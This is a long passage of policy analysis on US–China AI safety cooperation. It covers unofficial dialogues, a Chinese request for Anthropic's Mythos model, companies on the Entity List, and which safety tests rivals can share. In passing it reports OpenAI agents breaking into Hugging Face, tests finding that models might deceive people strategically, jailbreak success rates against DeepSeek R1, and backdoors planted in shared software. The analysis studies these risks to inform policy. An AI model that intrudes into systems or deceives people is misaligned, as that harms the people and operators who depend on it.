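On the available record, competition best explains why the two governments have agreed to so little, and weak institutions best explain why they have been slow to carry out what they did agree. No published account of any round gives suspicion of state–company ties as the reason a proposal failed. This is only limited evidence against suspicion as a cause, because the governments publish only short summaries and would be unlikely to give such a reason while calling the talks constructive. Mythos and similar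 models may also have increased both suspicion and the desire to talk, in which case the talks might have gone further without the suspicion. Any effect of suspicion should appear first in the incident channel, the only agreement so far that cannot operate without information from companies.

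## Unofficial talks and contacts between companies and scientists

The two governments held no official talks devoted to AI risk between May 2024 and September 2026, but scientists, think tanks and a few companies kept meeting. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial discussions on AI since 2023. Perceived government ties should matter a great deal in these meetings, because participants are assumed to speak for themselves.

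### Distance from the state, and closeness to it

Unofficial participants can raise ideas that officials can't, because they cannot commit their governments. If a Chinese diplomat asked whether American testers might examine a Chinese model for biological risks, it would sound like an offer, and withdrawing it later would be embarrassing. A professor can ask the same question, hear why the idea is unworkable and drop it. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that suits unofficial talks. The two governments have agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, and Sun suggests that unofficial participants start to define which other strategic weapons the principle could cover.

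This freedom disappears if the listener believes that the Chinese state told the professor to ask. A careful American will then answer as if to a diplomat and report the conversation afterwards.

Complete independence would not help much either, because a participant whom no official consults can reach an understanding with a foreign colleague and still have no effect on policy. Organisers therefore look for retired officials, former military officers and government advisers, but a suspicious counterpart is also most likely to take these people for government messengers. Some meetings, known as track 1.5, admit serving officials in a private capacity. The third China–US dialogue of this kind took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese government agencies and local authorities took part, and the American participants included the Asia Society, a private organisation, according to MLex's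 *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

American company staff can also seem close to their government. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Tarun Chhabra helped lead the US delegation at the official Geneva talks. By December 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security. Such moves from government to industry are common in Washington, but a Chinese scholar who meets an Anthropic delegation could reasonably wonder how much of the conversation will reach the White House.

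Participants can learn from these meetings even if nobody believes the other side is independent. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, separates trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in its understanding. An American cannot check a Chinese participant's claim that China takes a risk "very seriously", but Sheehan argues that a dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the risk. By this reasoning, a participant close to the state is more informative than an outsider, because the Americans learn what people near the government know. The meetings are less useful for finding out what a government might accept, since even a well-informed participant may be repeating an official position.

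### The request for Mythos in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted a closed-door, unofficial meeting in Singapore. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model on 7 April but was withholding it from the public because of its hacking abilities. At the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff and asked the company to change its policy so that China could use the model. Anthropic refused.

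The New York Times reported the exchange on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, and nearly everything publicly known about it comes from that article. The outlets that summarised it differ in tone. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* describes the representative cornering the Anthropic staff and pushing for access. *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, on the Ukrainian technology site Highload, describes an unusual request on the sidelines and a categorical refusal. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to Amodei himself, though he may only have set the policy his staff applied.

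The claim that matters most for perceived ties has the least public support:

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese think tank's representative asked for access, and Anthropic refused | The New York Times | Reported |
| The request alarmed the White House National Security Council | The New York Times | Reported |
| Beijing had almost certainly approved the request | US officials, speaking to the newspaper | Inferred, with no evidence given in the summaries |
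| Beijing is using every available channel to get the best American AI | Some Trump administration officials | An interpretation that goes well beyond this one request |

The summaries do not name the think tank. Neither the think tank nor Carnegie appears to have published its own account, so the Chinese explanation for the request is missing.

The officials' inference is plausible. Staff at state-linked Chinese institutions generally need permission for work trips abroad, and The Business Times reported that by August officials in Beijing were privately asking why Anthropic denied China access to Mythos. But "approved" could mean that a supervisor signed off on a conference trip, that a ministry knew the question might come up, or that the ministry wrote it. The representative was delivering a message only in the last case. The later official complaint doesn't show which of these happened,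 because plenty of people in China already wanted access in April, and a scholar could have decided to ask without prompting. Highload reports that analysts at the research firm IDC China were calling Mythos a significant threat to Chinese companies at the time.

If Beijing did write the request, it would have learned that the answer was no without having to ask formally. Governments have long used unofficial talks to float ideas they can later disown, and *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that such exchanges usually serve to test the ground before formal diplomacy. American officials were probably alarmed as much by what was requested as by who requested it, since a model that can break into American networks would be just as dangerous in Chinese hands if the ambassador had asked for it.

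Anthropic would almost certainly have refused anyway. It already barred Chinese-controlled customers, and it was keeping Mythos from nearly everyone. By July, Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software, included 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander say that it included no Chinese institutions. Perceived ties contributed indirectly, since the ban on Chinese-controlled customers rested largely on Beijing's power over Chinese companies. But Anthropic was applying a general rule and did not need to form a view about this particular think tank.

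The episode may have harmed unofficial talks more through the leak than through the request. A conversation on the sidelines of a closed meeting reached the National Security Council and then a newspaper in little more than a month. It is unclear from the summaries who passed it on. To a Chinese participant, the leak would look like proof that speaking privately to an American company is the same as speaking to the White House, as many in China already suspected. People on both sides now have a reason to say less at the next meeting, though no public evidence shows whether they do.

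The presidents nonetheless agreed to an official AI dialogue that same week. However, even supporters of the dialogue wanted to avoid discussing Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use such models for cyber defence, but they call the idea "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from Paul Triolo, and would keep it off the agenda. Some American politicians object to the dialogue itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an official channel would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

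### The company meetings of 2023

Well before the Singapore meeting, and more quietly, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises its report. The participants discussed AI's risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. Their ultimate aim was to find a scientific path to developing more advanced AI safely.

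A mediation group that usually works in conflict zones such as the Middle East convened the US-China AI safety talks. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. It was therefore not really a meeting of companies. OpenAI's staff could describe how their company tested its models, but a Tsinghua professor could not do the same for ByteDance. The reports give no reason for the Chinese companies' absence. They may have been wary of their regulators, uninterested or not invited.

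The organisers briefed officials in the White House and in the British and Chinese governments beforehand. This was prudent, as participants would have faced awkward questions if Washington or Beijing had learned of secret meetings from the press. It also meant that every participant's government knew about the talks. This reassured people in 2023, but three years later the mere suspicion that Beijing knew about a request in advance was enough to alarm American officials.

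The value of the Geneva meetings is hard to judge because they produced no published text and the favourable accounts come from participants. One participant argued that international standards on AI safety would be impossible without agreement among this group. The official Geneva talks followed four months after the meetings became public, but there is no evidence that the companies helped bring them about.

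Some Chinese companies did join later work on standards. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes how Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu announced security standards for large language models with Microsoft, Google and Meta in September 2024, through an academy based in Geneva. Four months later, the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies.

### Zhipu's commitments and its listing

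Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 AI developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List, alleging that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military.

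Zhipu had not published a framework when the Paris summit opened. Several companies that faced no sanctions also missed the deadline, so the delay should not be blamed on the listing. But the case does show that a safety promise may not change how close a company looks to its government. The Commerce Department was concerned with who benefits from a developer's research. The Seoul commitments concern what a developer does about dangerous models, and a company could keep all of them while selling to the Chinese military.

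American companies can still discuss published research with a listed firm, but export rules may cover unpublished test methods. A safety team that wanted to compare its tests with Zhipu's would therefore have to consult a lawyer first, and many teams would not bother. The US government could reduce this problem by writing an exception for safety testing, similar to the one it made for work on technical standards. After it listed Huawei in 2019, American companies held back from standards meetings that Huawei attended, so the Commerce Department wrote an exception in 2020 and later extended it to other listed organisations.

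Zhipu's listing did not stop other Chinese companies from signing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that 01.AI and MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed a domestic version, which an industry alliance drew up under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Beijing's backing makes these promises more likely to matter in China, but it also makes it harder for Americans to tell whether a signature reflects the company's own view.

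Relations between the signatories deteriorated in 2026. Anthropic, which had signed in Seoul, accused MiniMax of distillation, and American security agencies named both MiniMax and Zhipu in their advisory. Suspicion also grew on the Chinese side. According to an article published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database labelled a flaw in it a planted backdoor.

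The same article mentions press reports that an open model from Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. If so, a company on the Entity List helped respond to one of the year's most serious AI incidents without any contact with OpenAI, since anyone can download the model. Open models may let rivals benefit from each other's work when their companies can no longer easily talk.

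### The scientists' dialogues

Scientists have produced far more agreed text than companies have. The longest-running series of talks is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS, which have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller and focus more on extreme risks. Their conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners.

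| Dialogue | Main participants | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, 2019–2026 | Think-tank scholars, former officials, retired officers | Three reports on AI terms |
| IDAIS near Oxford, October 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western AI scientists | Call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Scientists and governance experts | Red lines for AI development |
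| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Scientists and governance experts | Call for emergency agreements between states and research on verification |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Researchers from universities, companies and public institutes | Priorities for safety research |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Scientists and governance experts | Call for developers to show that advanced systems will stay under human control |
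| Digital economy dialogue, Beijing, October 2025 | Former officials, academics, think tanks, industry | Consensus agreement |

The work on terms matters because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and can extend to political content, so a careless translation can make a technical proposal sound like a demand for censorship. Still, three reports on vocabulary are a modest published result for nearly seven years of meetings. Participants would say that much of the value lies in the private discussions. Xiao and colleagues say that the unofficial dialogues have also covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. Xiao adds that experts on both sides share many concerns regardless of politics. She is deputy director of CISS, which runs the dialogue with Brookings, and people who attend such meetings presumably favour cooperation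 more than those who decline.

The Singapore Consensus comes closest to a shared technical agenda. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended the conference that produced it, alongside academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also points out that rivals can share an interest in some of this work, as competing aircraft makers do in aviation safety. The signatories did not promise to do any of the research together.

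Industry has also taken part in unofficial talks on more contentious subjects. The October 2025 meeting on the digital economy covered semiconductors, and participants still agreed on a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

Most of the Chinese participants in these dialogues have some connection to the state. Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, who signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Western scientists have kept meeting them, evidently partly because of their access to leaders. Yao has been blunter about the danger of AI than many Western scientists. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, he warned that if humanity does nothing about far more powerful AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xi's approval does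 not make this warning insincere, and it may be one reason Yao can give it in public.

The think tank's representative in Singapore may have had no closer ties to the Chinese government than Yao or Xue. But the representative asked for a powerful model, while the scientists exchanged arguments and signed public statements. It would be good if Chinese officials read the IDAIS statements in full.

How much of what is said in these talks reaches policymakers is harder to establish. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao proposed in May 2026, before the Beijing summit, that the two countries set up a way to communicate about AI incidents and hold joint or parallel exercises to rehearse their responses to an AI accident. In September the governments agreed in principle to an incident channel. American and Chinese experts had been suggesting similar channels for years, so the idea could have reached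 the negotiators by many routes. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) continued to argue for practical cooperation alongside competition.

### CnAISDA, a partner of uncertain status

CnAISDA is meant to be the contact point for foreign AI safety institutes that want to talk to China as a whole. It debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, after groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed for a year to become China's version of a safety institute. The authorities accepted a network instead of choosing between them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and research bodies under the industry ministry.

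Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found little sign that CnAISDA was more than a name. As of mid-2025, it appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, and its listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order, which suggests that its founders were addressing two audiences.

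Fu Ying, who announced the association, said it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues consider this credible but could not determine what the relationship involves or which ministry provided the support. They think the government mainly wanted to take part in international discussions, while some of the scientists who built the network are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

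The uncertainty is useful to both countries. Beijing can take part in discussions of extreme risks without committing itself to regulate its developers, and it can ignore what the network's experts say abroad. Foreign scientists can speak to people who advise China's leaders without opening a formal negotiation. The network may also have some influence in China. Two months after the network's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies.

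The same uncertainty is the problem for a suspicious American. Someone at CAISI who sends a test method to CnAISDA cannot know which ministry will read it. One member, BAAI, is on the Entity List. Another, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and has an arm that serves the military industry, in part by turning what it calls "military-civilian innovation" into products. The center's role in the network may be purely administrative, but an official who wanted to block an exchange could accurately cite its military ties.

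A clearer legal status would solve only some of this. If Beijing turned CnAISDA into a government agency, its promises would carry more weight and Americans would know whom they were dealing with, but they would also be sure that its files belonged to the state. If it became a purely academic body, it would lose the access that makes it worth talking to. Dealing with individual members might work better. For example, an American institute could compare published evaluations with Shanghai AI Lab without involving the military-linked members.

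CnAISDA has also had few international forums to join. The United States and its partners launched an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 without China. In May 2026 OpenAI proposed a global body under American leadership, with China as a member, that could link CAISI to safety institutes elsewhere. Fox Business reported in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would support a Chinese role in setting global guidelines. OpenAI was thus publicly more open to including China than the US government appeared to be, which is evidence against any belief in Beijing that the two always take the same position.

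### How far suspicion limited these contacts

Ties to a state do not by themselves rule out cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute is openly part of the government, and American developers let it test their models before release. BAAI is awkward for American institutions to work with, yet Singapore has collaborated with it on red-teaming. Neither comparison is perfect, because Britain is an American ally and Singapore does not have as much advanced technology to lose, but they suggest that closeness to a government becomes an obstacle mainly when that government is a rival.

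Suspicion among rivals seems to have narrowed unofficial contact more than it has stopped it. Scientists kept meeting after the Entity List additions of early 2025, and published their most detailed research agenda that May. But it has become difficult to arrange anything that would give the other side access to a model, an unpublished test or a company's engineers. Trade secrets would restrict much of this access even if every company were independent of its government, just as Anthropic does not share its best methods with OpenAI. The added effect of perceived government ties is easiest to see where there is no commercial competition, as when American officials worry about what a network of Chinese research institutes will do with a safety test.

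Suspicion hardly affected Anthropic's answer in Singapore, but it turned a question at a conference into a matter for the National Security Council. As a result, a Chinese scholar might now hesitate to ask even for something harmless, such as a description of how Anthropic's partners report the flaws that Mythos finds.

In no public case have the two sides agreed on a joint safety project and then abandoned it because one side decided the other's participants worked for the state. Such cases would be easy to miss. For example, there would be no record if an engineer declined an invitation to Beijing because she hoped to get a security clearance, or if a Chinese developer skipped talks in Geneva to avoid explaining the trip to its regulator.

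## Technical studies: which safety work rivals can share

A shared definition of an AI incident and a technique for drawing out a model's hacking skills are both safety work, but only the technique would be very useful to a rival's military. A government that distrusts foreign companies therefore has to judge both the partner and what the project would share.

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed way of doing this. They consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

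- The work could make AI more dangerous everywhere, because it improves the best models as a side effect.
- It could help the rival catch up, even if it teaches the leader nothing new.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

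| Research area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and definitions) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
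| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are best suited to sharing because they record what both sides already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to judge a company's safety framework, without revealing how any model works. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own technology.

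Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it checks an existing claim. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than an open-ended search for what the dataset contained. The two sides can also agree in advance which facts to check. Building verification tools together is riskier. An inspector in a data centre might note how its security works, and a partner might build in a flaw that it could later use to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

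Evaluations are more sensitive because a good test is designed to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A technique for measuring an ability can therefore also improve it. The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what is shared. Sharing Inspect, Britain's software package for running tests, reveals very little, but rivals could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model as easily as to run a safety experiment.

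The researchers based these ratings on their judgement and did not measure how much any past exchange had helped a rival. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later work. That omission matters most for protocols, which are safe to share largely because nobody has to reveal anything new. A common definition of an incident would help two governments set up a warning channel, but a joint list of familiar good practices might change nothing.

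### If every partner reports to its state

Bucknall and colleagues rate research topics but say little about how independent a company partner is of its government. Suppose an American official assumes that Chinese intelligence will see everything DeepSeek learns, and a Chinese official assumes the same about Anthropic and the NSA. Each official would then set p at 1 in the qB − pL calculation, so a project would be worthwhile only if L is smaller than qB.

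The assumption makes almost no difference to protocols, because anyone can read a published standard, and little difference to verification software that the partners develop in public. It matters for anything they meant to keep between themselves, such as unpublished test questions or access to a new model. Sabotage is also more likely under this assumption, because an intelligence service might order a company to plant a backdoor in a joint project even if the company wants the project to succeed.

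An official who assumes that the other government will see everything in a shared project does not have to decide whether DeepSeek could refuse an intelligence request. The official has to judge instead whether the project would still be safe, and many useful projects would be.

However, the rule would also block confidential work with a partner that really is independent, such as privately warning the partner that users have found a way around its safety filter. Projects that use only public material also cannot examine unreleased models, which often worry governments most.

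### Comparing tests for dangerous capabilities

Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab want to find out whether their tests of hacking ability give the same answers. They could proceed in four steps:

1. Each names the abilities it tests and the score at which it would become concerned. This reveals its priorities.
2. Each describes its set-up, including who or what does the probing, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. This reveals how thorough the tests are, and therefore what they might miss.
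3. Both run the same public benchmark on a model that anyone can download. This reveals nothing about unreleased models.
4. If the scores differ, they change one part of the set-up at a time until they find the cause.

Some details that are safe to share can greatly affect the result of a safety test. If a model breaks into a practice system on 20% of independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A laboratory that allows one attempt could call the model safe when a laboratory that allows ten calls it dangerous. Sharing the number of attempts would resolve the disagreement without revealing how to hack anything.

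The two institutes should not exchange private test questions or their best prompts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a developer could use a test of offensive cyber skills to train those skills into a model. If every partner reports to its government, the questions would reach people whose job is to break into foreign networks.

Sheehan also thinks learning to test for an ability is close to learning to build it. He suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. This comparison is reasonable, but nobody can measure either percentage that exactly in advance, and a small gain in the ability to design pathogens could outweigh a large gain in a minor aspect of safety, such as politeness.

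Two institutes can use public benchmarks without revealing secrets, but developers' training data may include the questions, which inflates the scores. The benchmarks can therefore show whether the institutes measure in the same way, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a new model is. A neutral host, such as an institute in a third country, could write new questions and publish them only after both sides had used them.

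The two countries can compare some safety test results without any agreement. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk (Knight and Singer, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, 2026). The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several might deceive people strategically. An American institute could repeat much of this work on the freely available models and publish its own scores.

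### Testing a partner's closed model

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The tester and the developer would first agree on a question, such as whether the model can help someone attack a water system. The developer would then choose what kind of access to give.

| Access | What the tester learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through a monitored interface | What the model can do, plus answers that could help train another model | The tester's questions, and what it is worried about |
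| The same, with safety filters off | Also how much dangerous help the model gives without them | The same |
| A copy of the weights | Nearly everything, permanently | Very little |
| The developer runs the test and reports a score | The score, if the developer is honest | The tester's questions |

Testing a model can expose the tester's secrets as well as the developer's. If CAISI tested a closed Alibaba model for knowledge of biological weapons, its questions would remain in Alibaba's logs and might reveal which weapons American experts fear most. An official who thinks Alibaba reports to the Chinese state would have to assume that Chinese intelligence could read those questions.

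A neutral host could receive test questions from one side and access to the model from the other, then give both only the result they had agreed to share. Both sides would still have to trust the host. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each country when relations are bad, but Beijing might not accept an American ally as the host of a test. Singapore might be easier for both to accept. A sealed computing environment could also limit what the host and developer see, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials that kept test data private in this way.

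Limiting the number of questions in a test would help against distillation. A test that needed only 2,000 questions would yield far less training material than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, though even a few answers about an unusual capability could be valuable.

Chinese testers are unlikely to get this level of access to an American model soon, since even supporters of the official dialogue want to keep the subject off its agenda. American testers can get access more easily because almost all of China's leading models are open. Knight and Singer cite US government research that found DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting around its safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, versus 8% for comparable American models.

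Those figures cover models from 2025 and come from a government that is competing with China. But DeepSeek's supporters can download the same model and check the Chinese half of the comparison. Casper's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* proposes that the two countries cooperate on overseeing advanced open models. Neither side would need to hand over a model, but oversight is hard because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer cannot recall it.

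### Sharing the results of biological and cyber tests

A developer might discover that its new model gives beginners real help with a step in making a dangerous virus. Other governments would want to know, since a similar model could appear in their own countries within months. The developer could tell them progressively more:

1. **Whether the model crossed an agreed danger level.** This tells the rival that such a model exists, which might make it worth stealing.
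2. **The score.** This shows how large the improvement is, and how far behind the rival's own models are.
3. **The method.** This shows how to get the best performance from a model.
4. **The model's answers.** These are the dangerous knowledge itself.

For biology, the first two would usually be enough. In what Knight and Singer call a wet-lab proxy study, people with different levels of expertise attempt a laboratory task with an AI's help, and researchers compare their results with those of people who use only published literature. The task can be a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. Researchers could then report, for example, that beginners with the model finished the harmless task twice as often, without mentioning a virus.

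Cyber results are different because a software flaw loses most of its value once users install a patch, while instructions for making a biological virus stay dangerous. Whoever uses a model to find a serious flaw could tell the foreign government at once that it exists, report the details to the software's maker, and share them with the government after the flaw is patched.

The order matters because the assumption that companies report to the state is true for some software flaws. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it knows about or keep them for intelligence work.

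If a government shares test results without the methods, its rival cannot check them. The government could report a falsely low score to reassure the rival, or a falsely high one to frighten it into slowing down. A neutral host that had watched the test could confirm the score without revealing the method. Both sides should also leave out estimates of how much damage an attack would do, since these can require detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure.

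### Current proposals and their limits

RAND would mostly avoid technical cooperation and prefers discussion of risk management, thresholds for dangerous behaviour, and how to run a safety institute. It thinks Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

RAND worries that technical safety work spreads capabilities in unexpected ways. For example, researchers who study the inner workings of models, mainly to make them safer, have occasionally found ideas for more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. RAND also warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", for example by making the armed forces more willing to use AI that is only slightly safer.

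The seatbelt argument has some merit, but it applies to almost any safety improvement, including the nontechnical ones RAND recommends. Applied consistently, it would mean keeping Chinese AI unreliable, yet RAND also wants that AI to be safe because accidents can cross borders. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. That reply is more convincing for methods that improve performance than for a procedure for reporting accidents.

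MacCarthy and Schonander would have government experts exchange techniques on a short list of risks:

- AI that helps with cyberattacks
- AI that makes it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- unreliable AI that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure, for example by writing defective code

The list covers serious dangers that both countries recognise, but Bucknall and colleagues find that tests for the first two involve the most sensitive knowledge. An official could quite easily approve an exchange about defective code, but that exchange would do little to prevent a biological attack.

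Knight and Singer respond to this problem by separating how to run a test from what is in it. The two countries could discuss laboratory security, for example, or how to use one AI model to probe another. They would also share work on safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, but not techniques that require access to its inner workings. This is probably the best general rule available, but it needs careful application because someone who knows exactly how a filter works has a better chance of getting past it. Knight and Singer add that the technical capacity each side brings limits the value of cooperation, and say that China has less of the necessary testing infrastructure.

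A more ambitious proposal in China-US Focus is for the two countries to conduct cross-benchmarking and jointly track AI agents released by malicious groups. Joint tracking has the political advantage of targeting a common enemy, but either government might be reluctant to reveal how it detected an agent.

National AI institutes have tested models together, but only with institutes from friendly countries. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. That November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot exercise with test software from Britain and Singapore. Even these partners chose to test an openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on subjects such as general academic knowledge and performance in several languages.

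The United States and China could copy that pilot almost unchanged. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing models in many languages requires local knowledge, so each side would gain from the other's help. Chinese testers could check whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in a regional dialect. The exercise would show whether the two countries' institutes can finish a piece of work together, though neither government would learn from it whether the other's best model can design a virus.

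### Permissive action links

In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The recipient was the state itself, and the locks were useful only if they reached its military. Similarly, a technique that stops AI systems from copying themselves may protect Americans only if Chinese developers adopt it, including any that work for the armed forces.

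Washington was less generous to other countries. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with the locks. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, as Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have received help from Russia.

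The United States also decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that the locks would make Pakistan feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall risk.

To explain these different decisions, RAND emphasises earlier contact between experts, which the Americans had with the Soviets but largely lacked with China and Pakistan. Government control of the recipient cannot explain them, because it was complete in all three countries. Sharing locks was also easier because they do not make a bomb more powerful. Many AI safety techniques, by contrast, also make a model more useful.

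### Cooperation between nuclear weapons laboratories

American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began to work together directly in 1992, just after the Cold War. Nobody could have thought that either side's scientists were independent, since they designed their countries' warheads. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the programme, describes several conditions that made it possible:

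- **A shared danger.** The Soviet collapse had left weapons, nuclear material and experts poorly protected.
- **Money.** The United States helped to pay for security in a Russian system under severe financial stress.
- **Similar expertise.** The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so they worked as peers.
- **An easy start.** The scientists began with basic research, and the trust they built helped them move on to more sensitive work.

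From 1994 the American laboratories tried to do something similar with China, which had conducted about 45 tests. The Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the early contacts told Hecker that he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, if he came as a scientist, but had to go to the defence commission in Beijing if he came as an official, with "no mixing". Hecker found that the academy's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, so even a weapons laboratory could have some freedom in choosing its partners.

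The visits produced real knowledge but did not reveal everything. While Hecker's delegation was at the academy in October 1994, China tested a nuclear device at its test site in the northwest, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

Washington never gave the Chinese programme the freedom it had allowed the Russian one. Officials worried about espionage and about China's links to Pakistan and North Korea, so they limited the work mainly to preventing proliferation and securing nuclear material. The work still made progress, and in June 1998 the two sides held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to protect and account for nuclear material.

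The programme collapsed the next year. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A separate expert panel agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also saw potential value in contacts between the laboratories and recommended assessing them. American officials and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and China suspended its contacts with the laboratories for several years.

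The Americans had always known that their partners worked for the Chinese state. These ties did not prevent the programme from starting, but they made it easy to destroy once people believed that the Chinese side was stealing. Hecker, who strongly supports these exchanges, says investigators never proved the sensational claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. His account is still useful evidence of how an accusation can end work that had little to do with it, since securing nuclear material does not require warhead designs.

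The accusation also made the programme hard to restart. In 2004 a Chinese general asked for an American letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the US nuclear security agency got his colleagues to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The wording mattered because American suspicion had damaged the reputations of the Chinese scientists who most wanted to cooperate. Many people in China had come to believe that these scientists had copied American weapons.

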